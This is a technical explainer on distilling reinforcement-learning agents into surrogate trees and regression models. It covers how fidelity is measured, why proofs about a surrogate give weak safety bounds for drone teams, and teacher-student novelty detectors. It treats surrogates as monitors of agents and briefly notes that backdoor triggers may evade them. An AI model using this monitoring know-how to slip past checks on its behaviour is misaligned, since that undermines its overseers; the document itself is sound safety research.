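The proof holds even if the agent plays badly. In that case, some gaps are negative, which means the surrogate's action is better than the agent's if the agent plays on from there. Positive and negative gaps cancel in an average, so a loss near zero can hide large differences in both directions. It is safer to report positive and negative gaps separately.

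VIPER's sampling weight, by contrast, depends on the worst available action. In the corridor, attempting an unavailable move ends the episode with no reward, so the weight is 300 in every cell where the always-right surrogate disagrees with the agent. Its 99 disagreements total 29,700, while the always-left surrogate's total is 300. The weight is a cautious overestimate for choosing training examples. Used as a score, it would again rank the always-left surrogate higher, even though that surrogate earns nothing.

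### Fidelity and performance in trained agents

The corridor example is contrived, but similar reversals occur in Atari games. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) distilled agents for two of these games into trees and regression models. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, a logistic regression reached 82.9% fidelity but played badly. For one Road Runner agent, a tree with only 54.7% fidelity scored slightly higher than the agent.

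The surrogates in that study had very little training data. SILVER, the method the researchers extended, estimates how much each feature contributes to the agent's choice, groups states by those estimates, and looks for a state on the boundary between each pair of groups. With one group per action, that gives 36 training states for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 of Road Runner. A surrogate fitted to so few states, all near boundaries, could easily choose odd actions away from them.

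In *ReShap*, a later version of the work, Qian and colleagues dropped the boundary points and trained on every state the agents visited. Both contrasts softened. Logistic regression now earned 74.1% of the return of the corresponding Ms. Pac-Man agent, and the Road Runner tree earned 98.9% of its agent's return, so it no longer came out ahead. But a new reversal appeared in a game about landing a spacecraft:

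| Surrogate of one lunar-lander agent | Fidelity | Return, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The agent was one of the weaker ones in the study, and a small change in a low return can look large as a percentage. Even so, the surrogate that matched the agent less often performed much better. Match rates also aren't comparable between tasks. Dahlin and colleagues found that controllers for a racing game were essentially unusable at match rates up to roughly 60%, close to the rate at which the Road Runner tree beat its agent.

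Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That is sensible if the surrogate will replace the agent, but it is poor advice for an alarm, where the surrogate never acts. The logistic regression that landed so well would disagree with its agent in more than a quarter of states, so an operator would soon stop paying attention to the alarm.

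### Regions that an average hides

Since rare situations barely affect average fidelity, engineers should also compute fidelity separately for each kind of situation and each action. If a driving agent brakes hard in 0.5% of states, a surrogate that disagrees with it only in those states scores 99.5% overall but 0% on hard braking.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, did this for groups of people. They trained opaque models to predict income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and fitted simpler models to imitate them. If F is overall fidelity and F_j is fidelity on group j, their first measure is the shortfall of the worst-served group:

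$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

The second measure is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, which reached 7%. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups fell as much as 21% below overall fidelity. Rebalancing the groups during training reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

They also proved that a surrogate can make a model look as though it treats two groups differently, or alike, when it does not, and that the size of this distortion equals the difference between the groups in the surrogate's average signed error. The same arithmetic applies to an agent in two kinds of state. Suppose a car brakes in 4% of states both in traffic and on open roads, while its surrogate brakes in 10% of states in traffic and 4% on open roads. An auditor who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the car takes extra care in traffic. A match rate would not reveal which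 way the surrogate errs.

For the drones, a regional figure follows from numbers already given:

$$\text{gap in region} = \text{overall gap} \times \frac{\text{share of disagreements in region}}{\text{share of states in region}}$$

States within two cells of another drone account for 7% of the disagreements. If they make up 3% of all states, their disagreement rate is 2.1% × 7/3, or 4.9%, so local fidelity is 95.1%, compared with 97.9% overall. A disagreement in a region with 99.9% fidelity is fifty times rarer than one in a region with 95% fidelity, so an alarm there deserves correspondingly more attention.

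Measuring disagreement in a small region requires a large overall sample. Of 20,000 test pairs, a region with 3% of the states has 600, which is enough for a rough estimate. A region with 0.1% has only 20. Even if the surrogate matches the agent in all 20, the two could still disagree in up to about 14% of the region's states (at 95% confidence), or more if the 20 pairs come from one or two episodes. Engineers should also choose the regions before they look at the disagreements. If they search through hundreds of possible regions afterwards, some will look bad by chance.

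Fidelity can also drop sharply outside the range of the training data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on house prices in the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in that range but 0.289 in the lowest tenth of incomes. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because R² falls when the network's predictions vary less, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size, and the predictions may vary less among the poorest districts.

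### The same answer for different reasons

Two models can agree on an output and still respond to different parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this for eleven language models to learn when an open model, whose internals researchers can inspect, can explain a closed one. For each of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about a passage, they recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and recorded how much the preference changed, which they call that sentence's attribution.

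Between pairs of models, the median r² (the share of variation in one model's results that a linear fit to the other's explains) was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for attributions. When the researchers deleted single words, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168. So a surrogate can predict another model's answers fairly well and still be a poor guide to what drives them.

The comparison needs care, because the models agreed on answers largely by all identifying the correct ones. Most of the gap between the two figures disappeared when the questions were separated by their correct answer. The figures were 0.498 and 0.428 for questions whose correct answer is yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 for those whose answer is no. On questions that both models got right, attributions agreed more closely than the strength of the answers did. A match rate for drones has the same weakness, since any two competent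 policies will fly towards a visible target.

These language models had not learned to copy one another, so a distilled tree might do better or worse on this test. The test is easy to apply to agents. Engineers can take a state, remove a message or move a neighbouring drone, and check whether the agent and surrogate change their actions in the same way. A tree may match the agent's actions but ignore a message that the agent responds to, and the match rate does not detect this error.

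Average accuracy also hides differences between cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to identify the sentence in each passage that most influenced GPT-4o. In the one-third of cases where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words. In the other cases, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the reliable cases.

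### Fidelity to the agent or to the task

Eshbaugh raises a different objection, which is that a surrogate can be faithful to a model and still miss what makes the model perform well. On medical insurance costs, a neural network predicted the real charges with an R² of 0.87, and a linear model trained directly on the data reached 0.78. A linear surrogate of the network matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the real charges with an R² of only 0.67, so it lost the network's accuracy advantage over the directly trained linear model.

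A surrogate can be less accurate than the network in one part of the data and more accurate in another, even when its fidelity is about the same in both. In the house-price data, the surrogate predicted real prices much less accurately than the network in the middle of the income range. In the highest tenth, which neither had seen in training, its fidelity was almost the same, but it predicted prices more accurately than the network because the network had become unreliable.

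A surrogate used as an alarm should be measured by its fidelity to the agent, because it has to predict what the agent normally does. Eshbaugh's objection applies to the further inference that if the surrogate matches the agent, the agent is doing the right thing. This inference is easy to make without noticing.

### What a fidelity report should contain

No agreed standard exists. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations of AI models, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. For a surrogate that will serve as a monitor, the evidence above supports including at least the following:

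- The policy that was in control when the engineers collected the test states, the number of episodes as well as states, and any reweighting. If the surrogate might ever take over, the report needs a second set of scores on the surrogate's own states.
- The match rate, next to the score of a rule that always names the agent's most common action. For continuous actions, it should also give the tolerance and the average signed error.
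- The value-weighted loss, with positive and negative gaps separate and the largest individual gaps listed. The source of the value estimates belongs here too, because estimates from the agent itself share its mistakes.
- The returns of agent and surrogate in the task's own units. A bare ratio such as 198% can mislead when the agent's return is small.
- Fidelity for each region and each action, with the number of test states behind every figure. The regions should include those where an accident is most likely, even if the agent seldom visits them.
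- The results of changing one input at a time, especially inputs such as messages that could carry a trigger.

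## What a fidelity score guarantees about safety

Software can prove properties of a decision tree that it cannot prove of a large network. But a proof that a tree almost never steers two drones into each other may not hold for the network that the tree imitates. Farooq and Iqbal's drone study is a good test of whether such results transfer, because they checked the same properties on both the tree and the network.

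### Checking the trees

The trees described earlier, one for each of five drones, have a depth of 15 and a fidelity of 97.9%. Farooq and Iqbal translated them into models for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM takes a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and calculates how likely an event is over all possible paths, whereas a simulation samples only some of them.

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of drones, so the researchers checked for collisions (two drones in the same cell) one pair at a time. Five drones form ten pairs, and the sum of their collision probabilities can't be lower than the probability that at least one pair collides. A team of three is small enough to check as a whole, which gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from summing the pairs.

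The results for the trees are still estimates, for two reasons. First, while PRISM follows one pair of drones, the others move according to statistics from 1,000 recorded missions. Second, the model adds noise to the trees' choices. If a leaf matched the network in 94% of held-out examples, the model takes that leaf's action 94% of the time and a different action, chosen at random, the other 6%.

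Farooq and Iqbal estimate that the error from the statistics is at most 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so they add this up to 1.68 points. They conclude that the total stays well below their 1% limit on collisions, but 1.68 points alone exceeds it. The real error is probably much smaller, because the 0.08 points appears to be the change in the whole team's collision figure when they halved the data behind the statistics.

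The trees had to meet 18 requirements: five on safety, six on making progress and seven on cooperation. They met 16, including all five on safety, but did not capture all three targets often enough or divide the work between drones as clearly as required.

The researchers attribute the 1% limit to a 1983 circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The 2022 edition, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance*, advises pilots on how to watch for other aircraft but doesn't include the 1% figure, so it is safer to treat the limit as the researchers' own choice.

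### Checking the networks

Farooq and Iqbal then ran 10,000 simulated missions with the original networks in control. They published a comparison for six of the 18 properties:

| Property over one mission | Requirement | Trees | Networks | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
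| Drones always keep their minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
| The team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

The networks did better than the trees in every row. All three safety differences are slightly or clearly outside the margins of error, although Farooq and Iqbal describe them as within those margins. The differences are real but small, and they do not change whether any requirement is met.

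Much of the safety difference seems to come from the noise in the model. When the researchers removed it, the trees' collision rate fell to 0.25%, boundary crossings fell to 1.9%, and the share of missions with safe distances rose to 97.6%. Each change closed at least half of the gap. A random action is probably more dangerous than the one the network would have taken.

The simulation provides strong evidence about the networks, and that evidence does not depend on the trees. About 20 of the 10,000 missions (0.2%) included a collision, which is enough to put the networks' collision probability well below 1%. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes a method that relies only on direct testing. It runs the trained policy on independent random scenarios and accepts the policy, at a stated confidence level, if it finds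 no violations.

Other researchers state explicitly that a proof about a surrogate applies only to the surrogate. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) limits its guarantees to the distilled policy and adds that distillation can remove some of the original's erratic behaviour. The distilled policy takes the same action in nearly equivalent states, but the original may not, so a proof could rely on a regularity that the original lacks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about language model components and for that reason calls verification through a surrogate the weaker of its two methods.

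### The worst-case bound

Suppose engineers had only the proof about the tree and the fidelity score. They could still derive a limit on the network's accident rate.

Imagine that the agent and the surrogate start in the same state and have the same luck, so that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. They follow an identical path until the first disagreement. If the agent has an accident and the surrogate does not, they must have disagreed at least once. Therefore

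$$P_{\text{agent}}(\text{accident}) \le P_{\text{surrogate}}(\text{accident}) + P(\text{at least one disagreement})$$

The probability of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step. If the episode lasts H steps and the fidelity gap, averaged over those steps, is ε, the sum is Hε:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(\text{accident}) \le P_{\text{surrogate}}(\text{accident}) + H\varepsilon$$

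Farooq and Iqbal state this bound for their trees. With a collision probability of 0.3%, 200 steps and a gap of 2.1%, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, this does not rule out a network that crashes on every mission.

The figure of 4.2 is the expected number of disagreements per drone in a full-length episode (200 × 0.021). The bound treats each disagreement as an accident.

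A more careful calculation barely helps. If every step has the same independent probability ε of an error, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the probability that the first error comes at step t as ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Then the probability that a drone and its tree agree for all 200 steps is 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%, which leaves a 98.6% probability of at least one disagreement. The true probability of a disagreement may be lower if disagreements come in clusters, but it would have to be below 0.7% to be useful here.

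There is also no better general formula. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, for any reward, the surrogate's loss of return is at most RHε up to a constant factor, where R is the range of possible total rewards. If only an accident affects the reward, and reduces it by 1, then R is 1 and the formula reduces to the one above. If every step can reduce the reward by 1, R equals the number of steps, which produces the squared term in the bound from Ross and colleagues. The paper cites a three-state problem in which the loss is this large.

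In the Super Mario example from the previous section, the surrogate disagreed with the agent in one of the 200 states of the agent's episode, so Hε was 1, and that one missed jump ruined every episode. To improve on the bound, engineers need to know more about the disagreements than how many there are.

### What a 1% limit would require

The trees' collision probability of 0.3% leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements if the total is to stay within 1%. Spread over 200 steps, that allows a fidelity gap of

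$$\varepsilon \le \frac{0.01 - 0.003}{200} = 0.000035 = 0.0035\%$$

The target is one disagreement in about 29,000 choices. The measured gap is 600 times larger, and even the tree of depth 20 has a gap nearly 500 times larger than the target.

Confirming a gap this small would also take a lot of data. If the true gap is ε, the probability of n agreements in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when nε is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 0.0035%, engineers would need about 86,000 independent test states with no disagreements. Farooq and Iqbal's test set had 20,000 pairs, and about 420 of them were disagreements.

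States from the same mission are not independent, so, as Foster and colleagues point out, longer episodes do not necessarily make the estimate of a copy's error more accurate. Engineers can avoid the problem by counting missions instead of states. About 430 independent missions without any disagreement would put an upper bound of 0.7% on the probability of a disagreement per mission. Those missions again contain about 86,000 choices, but only the missions have to be independent.

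Direct testing is cheaper. By the same arithmetic, 300 missions without a collision support the 1% limit, and nobody has to build a tree.

The published bound covers a single policy. In a team, one drone's disagreement can change what all the others see and do, so the bound has to include the disagreements of all N drones, and its last term becomes NHε. The table shows this bound for the three team sizes in the study, calculated from the fidelity and the trees' collision probability reported for each.

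| Drones | Trees' collision probability | Measured gap | Worst-case bound | Gap needed for 1% | Choices without disagreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.8% | 11 | 0.0015% | 205,000 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21 | 0.0007% | 430,000 |
| 7 | 0.41% | 3.2% | 45 | 0.0004% | 710,000 |

Larger teams have a second problem, because the collision probabilities are summed over every pair of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a collision probability of 0.03% per pair would add up to 1.35%. The trees would then exceed the 1% limit even without counting any disagreements.

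### Where the disagreements lay

If all disagreements were as dangerous as the bound assumes, the networks and trees would have had very different safety records. Over 10,000 full-length missions, five drones and their trees would disagree roughly 210,000 times, yet only about 20 of the networks' missions included a collision. Even if a disagreement caused each collision, only about one disagreement in 10,000 would have led to one.

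Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the disagreements occurred. Of the disagreements, 68% were in crowded regions and only 7% were within two cells of another drone. A different choice in a crowded region may delay a capture, but one made beside another drone may cause a crash. This would explain why the safety figures differed by at most 0.6 points while the full-capture figure differed by 4.4.

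The explanation is plausible, but the safety figures would also differ little because collisions are rare under both policies, so their rates cannot be many percentage points apart. In relative terms, the collision rate changed more than the capture rate. The trees' collision rate was one and a half times the networks', while their full-capture rate was only about a tenth lower. One way to test the explanation would be to use the networks' actions in crowded regions and the trees' actions elsewhere. If location is the cause, the capture rate should rise to nearly the networks' level and the collision rate should hardly change.

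However, taking location into account does not lower the bound enough to meet the 1% limit. Suppose that only disagreements within two cells of another drone could lead to a collision. Each drone has about 0.3 of these per full-length mission (7% of 4.2), and a team of five has about 1.5. The bound for the team would fall from 21 to 1.5, which still allows for a crash on every mission. Meeting the limit would require reducing the number of disagreements counted by a factor of 3,000, and location reduces it only by a factor of 14.

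A disagreement in a safe region can also lead to danger later. A drone that turns left instead of right in a crowded but safe region may be in another drone's way ten steps later. The proof has to allow for this, and the 7% figure does not rule it out. Farooq and Iqbal leave tighter bounds for disagreements confined to known regions as future work. A measure such as the value-weighted loss would capture harm more directly than distance from other drones.

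### Ways around the bound

The bound is loose because it assumes that two policies end up in completely different situations after one disagreement. In many physical systems the policies stay close together, and engineers can measure how close.

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) checked the safety of networks that control a pendulum, a car on a hill and a pole on a cart from images. They distilled each network into smaller ones that take positions and speeds as input, then used a verification tool to compute every state the small networks could reach from a given block of starting states. They also ran the original network and its small copy from 60 random starts in each block and recorded the greatest distance between each pair of paths. They used the third-largest of these 60 distances as a margin, because a new random start from the same block has at most a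 5% chance of exceeding it. If the reachable states, widened by this margin, still lay within the target region at the end of the run, they declared the original network safe for starts in that block.

With several small networks per system, the method verified 79% of the truly safe starting regions for the pendulum, 72% for the car and 75% for the pole. Almost all of its "safe" verdicts were correct. A purely statistical test on the original network, with the same data, verified 66%, 47% and 67%, so the surrogates helped verify safe regions that direct testing missed. Geng and colleagues also tried bounding the difference between the two controllers' actions and allowing for it at every step. This verified only 41%, 27% and 72%, because errors that might have cancelled out accumulate instead.

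These systems have only two or four state variables, and the copies were small neural networks rather than trees a person could read. The method may also work poorly for the drones. Two drones that take different turns around an obstacle can be far apart within a few steps, and a margin as wide as that gap might cover much of the grid.

The loss of safety from errors that fade over time can also be bounded. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) trained a policy on a simplified flight model that ignores how long a drone takes to tilt, then bounded how much safety is lost on the full model, where a second controller tilts the drone. If that controller halves its error at every step, the initial error contributes at most twice its first-step effect to the bound, however long the flight. A decision tree surrogate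 has no comparable mechanism to make its disagreements with the agent fade.

The most direct solution is to put the verified tree in control, so that the safety argument no longer depends on how closely the tree matches the network. Bastani and colleagues proved that their repaired tree for simplified Pong never loses. The unrepaired tree had also played perfectly, and only verification revealed its flaw. The researchers could not tell whether the original network had flaws too.

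### Changed starting positions

All of these results depend on where episodes begin. Farooq and Iqbal placed the drones uniformly at random on the grid, so the 0.3% collision probability and the 2.1% fidelity gap are both averages over such starts.

An average of this kind can miss rare conditions under which the drones always crash. Suppose they crash whenever all five start in the same five-by-five block of cells in a corner. Under random placement, the probability of such a start is 4 × (25/400)⁵, or about one in 260,000. These crashes would add less than 0.001 percentage points to the collision rate, and the 10,000 test missions would almost certainly include none. But if an operator launched all five drones from a pad in one corner, they would crash every time.

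The proof of the bound still works for the new starting positions, but both terms on its right-hand side have to be measured again from there. Rabiei and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that the simplified and full models start from the same distribution. They note that the assumption could be dropped by accounting for the distance between the two distributions. For the drones, this would mean adding the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of starting positions. When every mission starts in a corner where random placement almost never puts a drone, that distance is nearly 1 and the bound is useless again. Geng and colleagues' margin also holds only for starts drawn from the distribution they sampled.

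Farooq and Iqbal's software can recalculate the trees' collision probability for any starting positions without training new trees, but this updates only the first term of the bound. To update the second, engineers would have to fly new missions from those positions with the networks in control and count the disagreements. They would also need new recordings for the statistics that stand in for neighbouring drones, since drones that start in a cluster may behave differently from drones that start scattered.

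## Disagreement as a sign that a state is novel

If an operator launches the drones from one corner, the collision figures no longer apply, and the operator would want a warning during the flight that the drones have entered states unlike those the engineers tested. Disagreement between the agent and its surrogate is a natural candidate for this warning, since researchers have long built novelty detectors on the same principle, mostly for images. Those detectors work well partly because of properties that a decision-tree surrogate lacks.

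### Why a copy goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. Training adjusts the student until its outputs match the teacher's on a set of familiar inputs, but does not constrain its outputs on other inputs. The size of the difference between their outputs can therefore serve as an anomaly score, a number that rises as inputs become less like the training data.

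Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used this idea to make game-playing agents explore. Their teacher is a neural network f with random weights that never change. Its outputs mean nothing and exist only to give the student something to predict. The student, f̂, learns to predict them on the states the agent has visited, and the score of a state x is the squared error:

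$$\text{score}(x) = \left\|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\right\|^2$$

The agent receives this score as an extra reward, so it seeks out states where the error is still high. As the agent revisits these states, training lowers the error and the extra reward shrinks.

To check that the score tracks novelty, the researchers trained a student on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros and some examples of one other digit. The student's error on new images of that other digit was smaller when the training set contained more examples of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, agents with the bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it.

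Novelty is only one possible cause of a large error. Burda and colleagues list three others: randomness in the teacher, a student that is too simple or lacks the necessary inputs, and training that fails to find the best student. They could rule out the first two because they designed a teacher that always returns the same output for the same input and that the student can represent.

Another bonus, which lacked this protection, rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. The agent trained with it scored only 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. The prediction error there never went away, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

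A surrogate tree can disagree with the agent it imitates even in familiar states, because the agent may choose actions at random and the tree may be too small or lack inputs that the agent uses. Disagreement therefore often means only that the tree is a poor copy, whereas a high score from random network distillation usually means that the student network was trained on few similar states.

### Students and teachers in factory inspection

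Factories have many pictures of good products and few of defective ones, and nobody can list every possible defect in advance. Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019), in *Uninformed Students*, addressed this with a teacher that had learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs to turn each small patch of an image into a list of numbers. They trained several students of the same design to reproduce those numbers, using only pictures of flawless products. With M students, the error at one pixel is

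$$e = \left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{y}_i - y\right\|^2$$

where y is the teacher's output, rescaled to a standard range, and ŷᵢ is the output of student i. They combined this with a measure of how much the students differ from one another, because students that agree on familiar patches tend to diverge on unfamiliar ones.

The method located defects better than the alternatives on MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 kinds of objects and textures. It averaged 0.857 on a scale where 1 means the flagged pixels overlap perfectly with the real defects. The best alternative, a network that tries to reconstruct the image, averaged 0.790.

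Deciding whether an image contains any defect is easier, and recent methods do it almost perfectly on this benchmark. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing gives 50%. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, reached 99.16% even when 40% of the training images were defective and unlabelled. Their method first measures how far each patch lies from its nearest neighbours in 100 random samples of the training patches. It then trains a student whose difference from the teacher matches those distances, and finally continues training on the images that look clean.

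The defective training images also appeared in the test set, so a student that had memorised them would have failed to flag them. This is encouraging for surrogates, because recordings of an agent may contain the behaviour that an alarm should catch. But a backdoor may be harder to detect than a visible scratch on a product, because it may consist of an ordinary action at the wrong moment.

### Comparing a model with its nearest examples

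A student does not have to be a neural network. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compared a classifier with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the class of the most similar training example. They first discard a fraction of the examples in each class that have few others nearby, since these may be errors or oddities. For a classifier h and an input x, the trust score is then

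$$\xi(h, x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example of any other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example of the predicted class}}$$

A score below 1 means that the nearest-neighbour rule would have chosen a different class. The score also measures how strong the disagreement is.

The same formula could apply to an agent, with its recorded states as examples and its actions as classes. Suppose the agent goes up, the nearest recorded state in which it went up is at distance 4, and the nearest in which it did something else is at distance 1. The score is then 0.25, and the agent has chosen a different action than it did in the most similar recorded state.

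Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a low enough trust score means that the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a high enough score means that it probably agrees. On five small data sets, the trust score picked out mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence. Its advantage shrank as classifiers became more accurate. On three sets of images, the score offered little or no improvement, and on a fourth, with 100 classes, the result was essentially negative. Distances tend to be less informative when inputs have many features, which is a concern for the drones, whose trees use 32 to 38 features.

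The trust score is also a poor measure of novelty because it is a ratio of two distances, and detecting novelty requires the distance itself. A state 100 units from the nearest example of the chosen action and 101 units from the nearest example of any other action scores 1.01. A state at distances of 1 and 1.01 gets the same score, although it is a hundred times closer to the data.

### Students that generalise too well

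A student can also match its teacher on anomalies, which keeps the score low when it should rise. Burda and colleagues acknowledged that, in their own method, a sufficiently powerful training procedure might find a student that matches the teacher on every input. Their digit experiment suggested that ordinary training does not do this.

Two models that are alike can agree even on novel inputs. Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, using tiny networks that take a single number as input. A student with the same one-hidden-layer design as its teacher still gave similar outputs well outside the training range, but a student with three hidden layers diverged from the teacher there.

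Their remedy is to use very different designs. The teacher is a normalising flow, a network whose structure guarantees that different inputs produce different outputs, so a defect always changes the teacher's output. The student is a conventional network that cannot easily imitate this outside the training data. The researchers compared several options on a benchmark that has both colour images and depth scans:

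| Detector (AUROC) | Colour | Depth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 69.8% | 82.2% | 90.9% |
| Student of the same design | 76.0% | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Same design, but deeper | 76.7% | 81.8% | 92.7% |
| Student of a different design | 88.0% | 83.3% | 93.7% |

The student with a different design scored 12 points higher than the matching student on colour images, but only 1.5 points higher on depth scans. Where depth data were available, using a matching student gave slightly worse results than using no student.

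In *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*, Deng and Li (2022) changed what the student receives. The teacher processes an image in stages, from fine detail to a broad summary. A narrow bottleneck compresses the results, and the student works backwards from the compressed version to reconstruct the teacher's internal features at each stage. The bottleneck retains what is needed to describe a normal product and tends to lose the traces of a defect. On a defective image, the student therefore produces features of a normal product while the teacher's features reflect the defect. If f_E and f_D are the teacher's and student's features at one location, the score there is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

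$$M = 1 - \frac{f_E \cdot f_D}{\|f_E\|\,\|f_D\|}$$

Deng and Li also considered the simpler remedy of making the student smaller. They argue that this helps only partly, because a weak student locates defects less precisely. A small surrogate tree has the same trade-off. It may fail to copy the agent in novel states, but it also fails in many ordinary ones.

In *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe students that still reproduce abnormal features despite reverse distillation, especially when one model has to cover many kinds of product. To counter this, the researchers paste artificial defects onto normal images and train the student to output the features of the undamaged original. With this addition, their method achieved the best results on three benchmarks for detectors that cover many products.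 It requires engineers to invent defects that are similar enough to real ones.

### What a tree does far from its data

A tree and a neural network have very different designs, so a tree should be less prone to copying the network's behaviour outside the training data. But trees have their own weakness. A tree's tests divide the space of possible states into boxes, one for each leaf, and the tree returns the same action everywhere in a box. The outermost boxes have no outer edge, so a state a thousand times further out than any training example still lands in some leaf and gets that leaf's usual action.

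In an invented example, an agent drives a car behind another car. It brakes if the gap in metres is less than twice its speed in metres per second, and otherwise keeps its speed. The distillation data come only from motorways, with speeds spread evenly from 20 to 30 metres per second and gaps from 20 to 100 metres. The surrogate is a decision tree with one split, and it brakes if the gap is below 50 metres. It agrees with the agent in about 94% of the recorded states.

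The last column gives the distance to the nearest edge of the recorded region, with speeds divided by 10 and gaps by 80 so that each feature's recorded range has a width of 1.

| Situation | Speed | Gap | Agent | Tree | Disagreement? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open motorway | 25 | 80 | Keep speed | Keep speed | No | 0 |
| Fast traffic | 29 | 55 | Brake | Keep speed | Yes | 0 |
| Car park | 2 | 5 | Keep speed | Brake | Yes | 1.8 |
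| Faulty speed sensor | 70 | 150 | Keep speed | Keep speed | No | 4.0 |

Disagreement flags fast traffic, which is familiar, and misses the faulty sensor, which is furthest from the data. A distance check flags only the car park and the faulty sensor. The example assumes that the network applies its two-second rule everywhere. A real network might behave differently at a reading of 70, but with only two actions available, it could easily still match the tree.

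Chance matches, like those of Menda and colleagues' pendulum controller, are a problem because an action carries little information. The image detectors compare lists of numbers, and a student is unlikely to match a whole list by accident. The drone has only five actions, so if the tree's action in a novel state is unrelated to the agent's and all five are equally likely, the two still match a fifth of the time. Waiting a few steps may not help, since the drone may stay in the same leaf of the tree while the network repeats the same action.

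Engineers therefore need a separate check on how far a new state is from the training states. A simple version stores the lowest and highest value of each feature among the training states in each leaf, and warns when a new state falls outside them. This check is easy to understand, but it misses unusual combinations of values. For example, a careful driving agent might never be 20 metres behind another car at a speed of 30. Both values lie within the recorded ranges, so the range check would not give a warning, and the agent and the tree would both brake, so there would be no disagreement. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded state would detect the unusual combination.

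Even that distance can mislead if the recordings include one stray example of tailgating, because every similar state would then look familiar. A density check avoids this by estimating how many recorded states are nearby, for example from the distance to the tenth-nearest state instead of the nearest. Jiang and colleagues' filter for isolated examples uses the same measurement.

When states have too many features for distances to work well, engineers could run random network distillation alongside the tree and train its student on the same states. The tree would then explain the agent's choices, and the student's error would indicate whether the state is familiar. A disagreement in a familiar state would suggest a limit of the tree or an oddity of the agent. A high error would be a reason for caution even if the tree and the agent agreed, though many novel states are harmless.

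### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

Most novelty detectors for agents monitor what the agent observes and do not need a copy of its policy. Some predict the next state from the current state and action, and treat a large error as a sign of change. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) tested PEDM, then the leading detector of this kind, on a subtle change. The simulated agents had learned to act in the presence of random noise. Partway through an episode, the noise at each step began to depend on the noise at earlier steps, while its strength stayed the same. Dirt on a camera lens has a similar effect, because it distorts successive readings in the same way. PEDM did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment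 itself.

The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, analyzes the last ten observations together. For each observed quantity, it calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these statistics to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one example from the rest. Unusual examples need fewer splits. DEXTER was the best detector in 30 of 32 tests with altered noise.

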